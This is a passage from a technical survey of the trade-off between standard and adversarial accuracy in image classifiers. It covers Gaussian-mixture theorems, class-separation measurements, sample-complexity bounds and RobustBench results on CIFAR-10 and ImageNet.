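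The weak coordinates are interchangeable and the loss is convex, so they all get the same weight. We can therefore replace them with their scaled sum z = (x_2 + … + x_(d+1))/√d, which follows N(4y, 1) when η = 4/√d. The score becomes w_1x_1 + vz, with w_1² + v² = 1. If v were below 1/√2, w_1 would be above 1/√2, and the inputs with a wrong strong coordinate would alone contribute a loss of more than 0.016(1 - p). Putting all the weight on z gives a total loss below 0.0004, which is smaller whenever p is at most 0.975. So v is at least 1/√2, and hence at least as large as w_1. The strong coordinate can then change the prediction only when z is within 1 of zero, which is rare. An attack of size 2η shifts the distribution of z to N(-4y, 1), which makes the classifier almost always wrong.

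Adversarial training adds ε‖w‖₁ inside the hinge. A weak coordinate with positive weight w_i then contributes a Gaussian term with mean (ε - η)w_i. Once ε reaches η, this term adds noise without lowering the loss on average, so the best weight is zero. Soft-thresholding discards a coordinate at the same threshold. If the training budget is still small enough for the strong coordinate x_1 to be useful, the classifier relies on x_1 alone, and its standard and robust accuracy are both p for any test budget below 1.

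The theorem may also explain why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input altered to fool one network also fools another. In this model, the effective attack pushes every weak coordinate towards the wrong class, whichever training sample a classifier learned from, so an attack on one ordinarily trained classifier works on the others.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes a similar selection in a small neural network trained on synthetic data, which included 70 features built to be non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at every level of sparsity in the data. At two of these levels, ordinary training dropped no features, so the network had room to represent them. Because the experimenters chose which features would be non-robust, the result is a check on the mechanism and provides little evidence about natural data.

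### The experiments of 2018

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that separates handwritten 5s from 7s in MNIST. They trained it with and without an ℓ∞ adversary that could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary classifier got 92% of clean test images right and 15% of attacked ones. It gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation with the label, while the adversarially trained classifier used only pixels above a certain correlation. On the training images, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 14% to 76% and lowered standard accuracy from 98% to 94%. The published test figures for the adversarially trained classifier can't be right, because they show higher robust accuracy than standard accuracy.

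They then trained an ordinary classifier, without adversarial training, on only the pixels most correlated with the label. With few pixels, it was more robust than the adversarially trained classifier. Adding weaker pixels raised its standard accuracy and lowered its robustness, as the model predicts. However, some of the weak correlations may be accidents of a finite training set, and relying on those makes a classifier fragile for a different reason.

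For neural networks, they used a small convolutional network on MNIST, and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of ImageNet regrouped into a few broad classes. They varied the number of training images and measured standard accuracy. With few images, adversarial training sometimes improved standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, apparently because the altered images served as extra training data. With more images the benefit shrank and then became a loss. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the ordinary network had a standard accuracy of 92.20%, and the ℓ∞ results were:

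| Budget ε | Ordinary network, robust accuracy | Adversarially trained, standard accuracy | Adversarially trained, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.99% | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 0.08% | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Training on an even mix of clean images and images attacked at 8/255 raised standard accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%. Leaving clean images out of training therefore does not fully explain the loss of standard accuracy.

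The direction of these results fits the theorem, but their sizes fit less well. In the model, the best robust classifier is equally accurate with and without an attack. The CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 loses another 38 points under attack, which discarding fragile features can't explain. The curves also stop at the full training set, so they can't show whether the loss of standard accuracy would persist with unlimited data, as the theorem requires. The later CIFAR-10 finding that the gap narrows as the training set grows suggests the loss might not persist.

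Current work still shows a loss of standard accuracy, though its size varies. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* also tests six-layer transformers on image classes not seen in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, it raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4%, while standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, which is less than the spread between runs.

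### What the proof needs

The distribution is only partly a Gaussian mixture because the strong coordinate takes two values, but this seems to matter little. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, replace the strong coordinate with a Gaussian one for one of their theorems and call the change a technicality. The weak coordinates don't need to be Gaussian either. The proof of Theorem 2.1 uses only that shifting them by 2η turns their joint distribution for one class into that for the other, and that the strong coordinate's mistakes are independent of the weak coordinates given the label.

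The adversary's budget ε must be large enough to reverse every weak feature. If half of them had means well above ε, the adversary could not reverse those, and a classifier could use them to correct the strong coordinate's mistakes. A budget of η erases the weak signal, and anything above η makes the weak coordinates point towards the wrong class. The proof requires the adversary to make them look exactly like those of the other class, which takes a budget of 2η. Between η and 2η, robust accuracy still can't exceed p, but the steep bound no longer holds, and the Bayes-optimal classifier in the table has 66% robust accuracy at ε = η.

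Which features count as fragile also depends on the norm. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the changes to all coordinates. A budget slightly above 1 can flip the sign of the strong coordinate, while shifting the sum of the 10,000 weak ones from its mean of 300 to zero takes a budget of 300. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over an ℓ∞ attack of size 2η and an ℓ1 attack of size 2. The ℓ∞ attack can reverse the weak coordinates of a positive input, and the ℓ1 attack can reverse the strong coordinate of a negative input. The two perturbed inputs then have the same distribution, so any prediction is wrong for one of them.

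In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) object to the definition of robust error that such results rely on, because the best guess for an attacked input in the proof really is the other label. Their definition counts a perturbation as adversarial only if it leaves the answer of some reference classifier unchanged, much like the stricter convention that Bubeck and colleagues mention. They prove that accuracy and robustness no longer conflict if the reference is the Bayes-optimal classifier, but note that a trade-off can return if the reference is less accurate. A person who sees only the strong coordinate would be such a reference, and would think that the attacked input had hardly changed. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on whose judgement the classifier is supposed to match.

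### When the strong coordinate is always right

The bound weakens quickly as p approaches 1. At p = 0.99, it allows a classifier with 99% standard accuracy to also have 99% robust accuracy. At p = 1, the strong coordinate predicts the label correctly on every clean input and on every attacked input with ε below 1, so the conflict disappears. The bound does not show whether real images are closer to this case.

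A standard learner may still rely mainly on the weak features at p = 1. One example is the earlier learner that multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results. With unlimited data and η = 0.03, it gives the strong coordinate a weight of 1 and each of the 10,000 weak coordinates a weight of 0.03. On average, the weak coordinates together contribute 9 to the score of a positive input, and the strong one contributes 1. This classifier correctly labels 99.96% of clean inputs, but only 0.4% under attack at ε = 0.06. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, started from zero weights, takes its first step in the direction of this classifier's weight vector.

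The outcome depends on the learner. At p = 1, the support vector machine of Theorem 2.2 would use only the strong coordinate, because no other weight vector of length 1 gives a hinge loss of exactly zero.

Suggala and colleagues describe a classifier that reaches the lowest possible standard classification error but is still fragile. The signal occupies k coordinates of a Gaussian mixture, and the other d - k are zero in every input. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and never changes those on the empty coordinates. An adversary can fool the classifier on at least 95% of inputs by adding a perturbation of order 1/√(d - k) to these coordinates. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the empty coordinates would be zero in those inputs too.

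## Whether real images force the conflict

Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness conflict in a distribution they designed for the purpose. But in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that photographs with different labels lie much further apart than the usual attacks can move them. They concluded that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on such images.

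### Distances between images with different labels

An adversary with budget ε can turn two images into the same image only if they are at most 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between differently labelled images in four datasets:

| Dataset | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
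| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures leave out a few faulty images, such as an SVHN image that appears twice, once labeled 1 and once labeled 5.

If any two possible inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart, a classifier can label every input correctly, even after an attack that moves it by less than r. It does so by assigning each input to the class with the nearest possible member. The attacked input is still within r of its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every other class. Yang and colleagues also show that such a classifier can be smooth, with class scores that change by at most 1/r per unit of distance near the data.

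Two Gaussian distributions never meet this condition, because each extends over the whole space. The Tsipras distribution doesn't meet it either. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification comes from training methods and is not intrinsic.

Their experiments suggest that some methods don't make the network smooth enough, and that the ones that do make it smooth generalise badly. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Its standard accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 93.8% for an ordinary network. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, helped most on SVHN. Combined with TRADES, a method that penalises predictions for changing within the budget, it gave 94.1% standard and 62.4% robust accuracy, while the ordinary network with dropout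 had a standard accuracy of 96.7%. On CIFAR-10, most of the loss in accuracy remained with dropout. On MNIST, adversarial training barely changed standard accuracy, with the larger of two networks scoring 99.48% with it and 99.51% without.

### What distances in a sample leave open

The theorem concerns every image that could occur, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that any close pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. The Gaussian mixture shows why that reply is weak. If we draw 25,000 inputs from each class in the earlier example, with 10,000 coordinates of mean 0.03 and noise 1, the closest pair with different labels will be about 4.4 apart, because among so many noisy coordinates at least one nearly always differs a lot. That distance is more than 70 times 2ε when the budget ε is 0.03, yet at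 this budget no classifier has a robust accuracy above 50%.

A check in the appendix of Yang and colleagues' paper supports the same conclusion. They gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distances fell to 0.125 between training images and 0.098 between test and training images, but both stayed above the threshold of 0.062. MNIST with random labels also stayed above its threshold of 0.2. Nobody can predict a random label on a new image, so a dataset can pass this test even when no accurate classifier exists. Yang and colleagues ran the check to show that real labels separate the images better than random ones, and the results confirmed this.

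They also trained networks that reached at least 99.9% robust accuracy on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, but the training data included the test images. This shows that networks of ordinary size can fit those images robustly, but not that they could classify new images robustly. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, adds that there is no standard way to measure class separation on real datasets.

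The distances show that, apart from the faulty images, the datasets contain no pairs that an attack within the usual budget could make identical, which rules out one simple source of conflict.

Even if a perfect robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this with a family of distributions in which the sign of the last coordinate always equals the label, so an ordinary learner can classify perfectly using that coordinate alone. The other d - 1 coordinates also determine the label, through an arbitrary function on the corners of a cube. If the adversary can reverse the last coordinate, a robust classifier has to compute this function, and each training example reveals its value at only one corner. With 30 such coordinates there are about a billion corners, so a million examples cover at most 0.1% of them, and the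 learner can only guess on the rest.

Real images are surely more regular than an arbitrary function. Still, the example shows that a robust classifier can exist even when no training method could succeed, so its existence does not imply that the training method is at fault.

### When robust classifiers have to be more complex

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) proposes that a robust classifier may exist but be more complex than the ones people train. Like Yang and colleagues, he rejects the idea that the images force the conflict, because humans seem to classify images robustly.

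In his simpler construction, every coordinate is +1 or -1 and matches the label with probability 0.51. With 10,000 coordinates, the sign of their sum is right 97.7% of the time. An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 1/2 can shift the sum by 5,000, while its average is 200, so robust accuracy is practically zero. Random noise of the same size lowers accuracy only to about 97.3%.

The remedy is to round each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and -1 before adding. Rounding undoes every perturbation smaller than 1, so robust accuracy is also 97.7%. But a classifier that rounds is no longer linear, and linear classifiers can't escape the conflict. For those that simply add up some of the coordinates, Nakkiran proved that

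robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1

where γ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. A classifier that uses one coordinate is right 51% of the time with or without an attack. One that adds 101 coordinates has a standard accuracy of 58%, but its robust accuracy is below one in a million.

Rounding works because the coordinates take only two values, with an empty gap between them. The Gaussian mixture has no such gap, and a linear classifier is already the best robust one. Classifier complexity therefore can't explain any conflict in the two-class mixture.

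Rounding is only a small addition to a linear classifier, so Nakkiran gave another construction in which robustness requires far more computation. Each example starts with a string z of n random bits and has the label g(z), where g is a function that no feasible algorithm can predict much better than chance. The input consists of z and one extra coordinate equal to ε·g(z). An ordinary classifier reads the label from the extra coordinate. An adversary can erase that coordinate with a change of ε, and then the only way to find the label is to compute g. A robust classifier exists, but it needs time exponential in n.

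Nakkiran doesn't expect such functions in nature. He notes that g need only be too hard for the networks in use, which suggests that larger networks should lose less accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists four CIFAR-10 networks from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, a work of 2021. All four trained with an extra million synthetic images and differ mainly in size:

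| Network, smallest first | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 83.5% | 56.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.3% | 60.7% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 88.5% | 64.6% |

Both accuracies rise with size and then level off, but ordinary networks also improve with size. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, lists accuracies of 93.0% for an ordinary ResNet-18, which closely resembles the smallest network, and 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. The accuracy lost to robustness therefore falls only from about 9.5 points to 8.7 between these two sizes, which is weak support for Nakkiran's explanation.

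*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, by Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, objects that a lack of expressive power seems an unlikely cause of the conflict, since deep networks can fit even random labels. But a network that can represent a complex classifier may still not find it in training. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on synthetic data with simple and more complex features. When the attack budget exceeded the margin of the simple features, classifiers with perfect robust accuracy still existed, but they had to use both kinds of feature. Adversarial training failed to find them and ended at 50% accuracy, with or without an attack.

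Evidence on images is mixed. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that nudging networks towards more complex functions made them more robust to four gradient-based attacks. Against an attack that uses no gradients, nudging them towards simpler functions could help instead. The first result may only mean that more complex functions made the gradients less useful to the attacker.

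### Correct extra data can raise standard error

Raghunathan and colleagues offer an explanation of how adversarial training can hurt even when the optimal predictor is perfectly accurate, perfectly robust, and simple enough for the learner to represent. The altered inputs keep their correct labels, so adding them rules out only wrong predictors. But when many predictors still fit all the data, the extra points can lead the learner to choose a worse one.

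Their smallest example is a noiseless regression problem with three coordinates. The target is ⟨θ,x⟩, and the learner picks the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Suppose θ = (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). The learner picks (0, 0, 1), which gets the first weight wrong and the second right. Adding the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct target of 1, changes the learner's choice to (1/2, 1/2, 1). This halves the error in the first weight but makes the second wrong by 1/2.

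Whether this helps depends on how much each coordinate varies in the test data. If the first has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to (1 + 10)/4 = 2.75. If both have variance 1, it falls to 0.5. In general, let v be the part of θ that the extra points newly reveal and w the part that remains unknown. The standard error then falls by

v'Σv + 2w'Σv

where Σ is the covariance of the inputs. The second term can be negative and larger than the first, in which case the extra points do harm. It vanishes when Σ is the identity matrix, or when the data cover every direction, since w is then zero. The harm in this model is therefore temporary, and enough data remove it. This fits the narrowing gap that Raghunathan and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

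Another of their examples uses perturbations that leave the target unchanged. The true function is a staircase, and most inputs fall on a few of its steps. With few training points, an ordinary smooth fit is close to a straight line, which follows the staircase quite well. Training on small shifts along each step forces the curve to be flat there, and the curve then has large errors on the rarer inputs further out.

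Their remedy is robust self-training. An ordinary model labels a large set of unlabelled inputs, and the robust model also trains on these, which keeps its predictions close to the ordinary model's. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, they prove that the robust model's standard error never exceeds the ordinary model's, and that its robust error equals its standard error.

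On CIFAR-10 with half a million unlabelled images, robust self-training recovered much of the standard accuracy lost in adversarial training. Standard accuracy was 95.2% with ordinary training, 87.3% with adversarial training alone, and 91.8% with robust self-training, which also raised robust accuracy. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary network that used the same unlabelled images. It scored 96.4%, so a loss of 4.6 points remained. Image networks don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so this remaining loss doesn't contradict it.

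The conflict also depends on the type of attack. When the adversary could rotate and shift the images instead of changing pixel values, robust training raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%.

### How far the boundary has to move

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove a limit on the conflict for small budgets ε. Their result covers two classes and allows any classifier. Within any bounded region, the distance between the optimal robust classifier's boundary and the Bayes-optimal boundary is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it may have corners.

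Let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the densities of the positive and negative class, each weighted by how common the class is. The Bayes boundary is where the two are equal. Under attack, a positive input counts as correct only if it lies at least ε inside the positive region, and a negative input only if it lies at least ε outside. If the robust boundary is flat, then at every point x on it

ρ₁(x - εν) = ρ₀(x + εν)

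where ν is the direction pointing straight out of the positive region. If the two sides differed, moving the boundary slightly would lower the robust error. A curved boundary adds correction factors of order ε.

The densities change little over a distance of ε, so the relative difference between ρ₁ and ρ₀ on the robust boundary is of order ε. Morris and colleagues assume that this difference grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. The robust boundary must therefore lie within a distance of order ε from the Bayes boundary.

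For a Gaussian mixture with classes of unequal size, the balance condition gives the same threshold that Dobriban and colleagues found. When the means are ±1, the noise is 1 and 20% of examples are positive, the Bayes-optimal threshold is 0.693. It moves by 0.007 at ε = 0.01 and by 0.077 at ε = 0.1, roughly in proportion to ε.

The argument for boundaries with corners is different. Suppose the robust classifier's positive region sticks out a distance D beyond the Bayes boundary. Cutting a ball of radius about D/2 out of the protruding part lowers the error by an amount proportional to D, because negative inputs are more common there. But the adversary can exploit a thin shell around the hole, which raises the error by an amount proportional to ε/D. The cut lowers the robust error overall whenever D is larger than some multiple of √ε, so an optimal classifier's positive region can't stick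 out further than that.

These bounds are on distance rather than error rates. Standard accuracy is flat near its maximum, so for smooth boundaries the loss in accuracy is roughly of order ε², the same rate that Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues found for Gaussian mixtures.

The bound of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe the result as a conflict among linear classifiers. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues fix the distribution and let ε shrink, while the Tsipras conflict needs ε to be at least twice the mean of each weak coordinate. The constants in the Morris bounds depend on the distribution, and no one has estimated them for images. In the smooth case, they grow in proportion to the dimension.

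Morris and colleagues also require inputs to occur everywhere, including on the boundary, which is nearly the opposite of Yang and colleagues' assumption that an empty gap separates the classes.

A finite-data version of the theorem needs a sample size of order ε^(-Cd), with C between 3/2 and 3. For CIFAR-10, where images have d = 3,072 pixel values and ε = 8/255, that is more than 10^6,900 images. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for any network trained on real images, even if the optimal robust boundary is close to the Bayes boundary.

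### The cost in current models

If images forced a large conflict, better training would not remove the loss of standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the loss has shrunk a great deal. RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, supplemented by stronger attacks where researchers have found them. In April 2026 its ℓ∞ leaderboard for ε = 8/255 included these entries:

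| CIFAR-10 classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training as of 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Most robust network (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MixedNUTS, a robust and an ordinary network combined (2024) | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% |

The gap in standard accuracy between robust networks and the ordinary network on the leaderboard has fallen from 7.6 points to 1.1. The gap between a robust network's own standard and robust accuracy has fallen from 43 points to 20. The leaderboard has no entries newer than 2024, so it shows no further progress since then.

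The 1.1 points probably understate the cost. The most robust network is much larger than the ordinary one and trained with 300 million synthetic images, which the ordinary one didn't have. Bunzel compared all the robust models on RobustBench with several sets of ordinary classifiers. The average losses of standard accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Comparison | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 |
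|---|---|---|
| All robust models, against ordinary networks of the same or similar design | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| Ten most robust models, against the median ordinary classifier | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Ten most robust models, against the best ordinary classifier | 5.9 | 13.1 |

The first row includes many old models. The last row compares robust networks with ordinary classifiers of very different designs, so part of the 13.1 points comes from general advances in image classification that researchers haven't applied to robust training. Bunzel finds that the gap to the best ordinary classifier has narrowed over the years on both datasets. For the average robust model of the most recent year, it is still more than 6 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 13 on ImageNet. The 30 robust ImageNet models average 73.1% standard and 46.7% robust accuracy, a difference of 26 points. The ten most robust average 77.9% standard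 accuracy.

Small networks still lose much of their standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained for robustness. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its new training method with established ones on PreActResNet-18. Two of the established methods, from 2020 and 2023, reach standard accuracies of 81% to 82% and robust accuracies of about 50%. Their standard accuracies are roughly 11 to 12 points below the 93.0% that Bunzel lists for an ordinary ResNet-18. The largest networks with the most data lose much less, so most of the small networks' loss can't come from the images themselves. The images could still cause a conflict of a point or two. The leaderboards can't rule this out because they include no ordinary network of the same size as the best robust one and trained on the same synthetic images.

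## The number of samples a robust classifier needs

A learner normally has to estimate μ from examples, and an estimate that is accurate enough for clean inputs can be far too inaccurate under attack. Schmidt and colleagues studied a version of the Gaussian mixture where one example is enough to classify clean inputs with at most 1% error. They proved that the number of examples needed to resist an ℓ∞ attack of fixed size in this version grows roughly as √d.

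### Learning from a single example

In their version, μ has length √d, so a typical coordinate has size 1. The noise is independent across coordinates, and its standard deviation σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). As before, the learner's weights are the sample mean, which is the average of each input multiplied by its label. With one example, the weights are yx.

One example can be enough because two inputs from the same class share the mean μ. Their inner product ⟨x,x'⟩ averages ‖μ‖² = d, and the noise adds a random error of about σ²√d. The average is much larger than the error when σ² is well below √d, which gives the limit of d^(1/4) on σ. Cagnetta and colleagues simplify the proof by rotating the axes until μ = (√d, 0, …, 0). This leaves the standard error unchanged because the Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction. The rotation changes which perturbations an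 ℓ∞ adversary can make, so the same simplification doesn't work for robust error.

The average of n examples is μ plus noise of standard deviation σ/√n in each coordinate. Its product with μ is close to d, and its length is close to √d·√(1 + σ²/n). The formula for standard accuracy then gives

standard accuracy ≈ Φ( (√d/σ) · √(n/(n + σ²)) )

The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and μ. With d = 1,000,000 and σ = d^(1/4)/2 (about 15.8), the cosine after one example is only 0.063, so the weights are almost at a right angle to μ. Standard accuracy is still 99.997%, because each class mean lies 63 standard deviations from the best boundary, far enough that even a badly tilted boundary separates the classes.

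### The same learner under attack

An ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, which is at most ε√d‖w‖₂. So, approximately,

robust accuracy ≥ Φ( (√d/σ) · (√(n/(n + σ²)) - ε) )

Since √d/σ is large, robust accuracy is close to 100% once the cosine is slightly above ε. For small ε this happens at about n = ε²σ², which is a constant times ε²√d when σ² is proportional to √d. The upper bound of Schmidt and colleagues has this form. For ε up to 1/4, the sample mean has at most 1% robust error with a constant times ε²√d examples, and a single example is enough if ε is at most d^(-1/4)/4.

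The inequality is cautious because ‖w‖₁ reaches √d‖w‖₂ only when all weights have the same size. Suppose instead that the coordinates of μ are themselves draws from a standard Gaussian. Then ‖w‖₁ is about 80% of that maximum, and for d = 1,000,000 and σ = 15.8 the sample-mean classifier has these limits:

| Examples | Largest ε with 99% robust accuracy | ε at which robust accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|
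| 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 250 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Unlimited | 1.21 | 1.25 |

Standard accuracy is at least 99.997% in every row, so a test on clean inputs would hardly distinguish the classifier trained on one example from the one trained on 250. Robust accuracy falls sharply over a narrow range of budgets. With one example, it drops from 93% at ε = 0.05 to 15% at ε = 0.1.

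### Why every algorithm needs more examples

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to all learning algorithms, including those that learn nonlinear classifiers and have unlimited computing power. If the number of samples n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, the average robust error is at least (1 - 1/d)/2, which is close to the error of random guessing. The upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant factor and a factor of log d.

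The proof starts by drawing μ from a Gaussian prior, N(0, I), which gives it a length of about √d. It then bounds the robust error averaged over this draw. An algorithm that does badly on average must do badly for at least one μ.

Next, multiply each training input by its label, which turns the data into n noisy copies of μ. Let z̄ be their average. By the standard rule for combining a Gaussian prior with Gaussian data, someone who has seen the data should believe that

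μ ~ N( m, σ²/(n + σ²) · I ), where m = n z̄/(n + σ²)

The posterior mean m is the sample average shrunk towards zero. When n is much smaller than σ², it shrinks a great deal.

Given the training data, a fresh input with label y follows a Gaussian centred at ym. The covariance is the same for both labels and combines the noise in the input with the remaining uncertainty about μ. The learned classifier depends only on the training data, so given that data it is fixed and independent of the fresh input.

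If every coordinate of m is at most ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract ym from the new input. Positive and negative inputs then follow the same distribution, centred at zero. A classifier that outputs -1 on a share q of that distribution is wrong on a share q of the positive inputs and 1 - q of the negative ones, so its average error is 1/2 for any q.

It remains to check how large m is. Before anyone sees the data, each coordinate of z̄ has variance 1 + σ²/n, so each coordinate of m has variance n/(n + σ²). With v a vector of d independent standard Gaussian variables, this gives

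average robust error ≥ ½ · P( √(n/(n + σ²)) · max_j |v_j| ≤ ε )

The largest of d Gaussian variables is about √(2 log d) in size. For n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 log d), the probability is at least 1 - 1/d. Substituting σ² proportional to √d gives the theorem.

The argument resembles the shift argument for a known distribution, but the adversary removes only the information the learner could have had about μ. The true μ may have coordinates much larger than ε, and someone who knew μ could classify robustly.

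Because m depends on the training data and not on the algorithm, the same perturbation works against every learner trained on those data and for every new input of a class. Schmidt and colleagues connect this with the way adversarial examples transfer between neural networks. They add that the adversary can achieve the same effect without changing individual inputs, by moving the class means by m before the test data are drawn. A classifier trained on few examples is therefore equally vulnerable to a small, adversarially chosen change in the test distribution.

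A learner could need fewer samples than the theorem requires if real data were less noisy than the theorem assumes, or if the learner had some prior knowledge of μ. A learner that already had the information that all coordinates of μ were equal would only have to find their common sign, and one example would be enough for that. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building more prior knowledge into a model may help robustness, although machine-learning practice usually avoids it.

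### How tight the lower bound is

The lower bound is weak in a million dimensions. It applies only when n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 log d), and with σ = 15.8, even n = 1 doesn't meet this condition unless ε is above 0.66. The probability formula is sharper, and shows that no learner with one example can exceed 50.5% robust accuracy once ε reaches about 0.36. The sample mean fails at ε = 0.08, and neither bound shows how well the best learner can do when ε is between 0.08 and 0.36.

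The posterior settles the matter. After seeing the data, the learner faces a Gaussian mixture whose means ±m and covariance are both known, so the best classifier is the one for a known distribution, with m soft-thresholded at ε. This is the lowest average robust error that any algorithm can achieve under the Gaussian prior. At ε = 0.25 the robust accuracies are:

| Examples | Sample mean | Best possible learner |
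|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 56% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 90% |
| 10 | 42% | 99.98% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A robust classifier needs more data, since even the best learner is close to guessing after one example. But using the sample mean as the classifier's weights makes this need look larger than it is. The sample mean has hundreds of thousands of small entries that are mostly noise, and each one increases ‖w‖₁ and therefore the damage an attack can do. Soft-thresholding removes these entries and keeps the coordinates with the strongest evidence.

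These strongest coordinates also explain the factor log d. The proof requires that the adversary can erase the largest coordinate of m, which is about √(2 log d) times the typical size. Otherwise, a few coordinates keep some signal that a learner can use. For a Gaussian μ and a fixed ε, the best learner needs on the order of ε²√d/log d examples as d grows, which matches the form of the lower bound. Dan and colleagues mention that Bhagoji and colleagues slightly improved the bound in the same setting.

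With an ℓ2 budget of ε√d, which allows every ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε, the factor disappears. The adversary can then erase m when the length of m is below ε√d, that is, when √(n/(n + σ²)) is below ε. The sample mean starts to succeed at the same threshold.

The lower bound on robust error goes no higher than 1/2, because a classifier that always gives the same answer achieves that error. Schmidt and colleagues left open whether a classifier that has high standard accuracy but was trained on too few examples to be robust must fail on nearly all inputs under attack, as the sample-mean classifier does here.

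### Two-valued inputs

The number of examples needed for standard classification doesn't determine the number needed for robust classification. Schmidt and colleagues showed this with a second distribution, the Bernoulli model. The positive class has a pattern θ of d signs, which the learner doesn't know, and the negative class has the pattern -θ. Each coordinate of an input is +1 or -1 and matches the corresponding sign in its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, independently of the other coordinates.

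Let d = 1,000,000 again and τ = d^(-1/4), so that a coordinate matches the pattern 53.2% of the time. The coordinate's mean has size 2τ = 0.063 and its noise is close to 1, the same ratio as for a typical coordinate in the Gaussian example. Training on one example again gives a standard accuracy of about 99.997%.

Under an ℓ∞ attack, however, the two models differ. As in Nakkiran's similar construction, rounding each coordinate to +1 or -1 undoes any attack with ε below 1. A learner can therefore take its weights from one example, round each test input, and keep its full accuracy.

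Linear classifiers can't round their inputs, and for them the need for more examples returns. With weights from one example, a linear classifier falls to 50% robust accuracy at ε = 4τ² = 0.004. With weights equal to θ, it lasts until ε = 2τ = 0.063. Schmidt and colleagues prove that above 3τ every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however much data it had. Below 3τ, they prove that the average robust error of a learned linear classifier is at least 1/2 - γ if

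n ≤ c ε²γ² d / log(d/γ)

where c is a constant and γ is any number between 0 and 1/2. At the budgets that matter here, ε is of order d^(-1/4), so ε²d is of order √d and the requirement is about the same as in the Gaussian model.

The proof again bounds what the learner can infer from n examples. The evidence about any one sign of θ is weak, so the learner's expected value for that sign is at most of order τ√(n log d). The average score on a fresh input is therefore at most of order τ²√(n log d) times ‖w‖₁. The attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from this score, so it succeeds unless n is at least of order ε²/(τ⁴ log d).

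Schmidt and colleagues were thinking of handwritten digits, because most pixels in MNIST images are nearly black or nearly white. They think the contrast suggests that defences have to suit the data, and that success on MNIST is weak evidence that a defence will work on photographs.

### How fast the remaining error disappears

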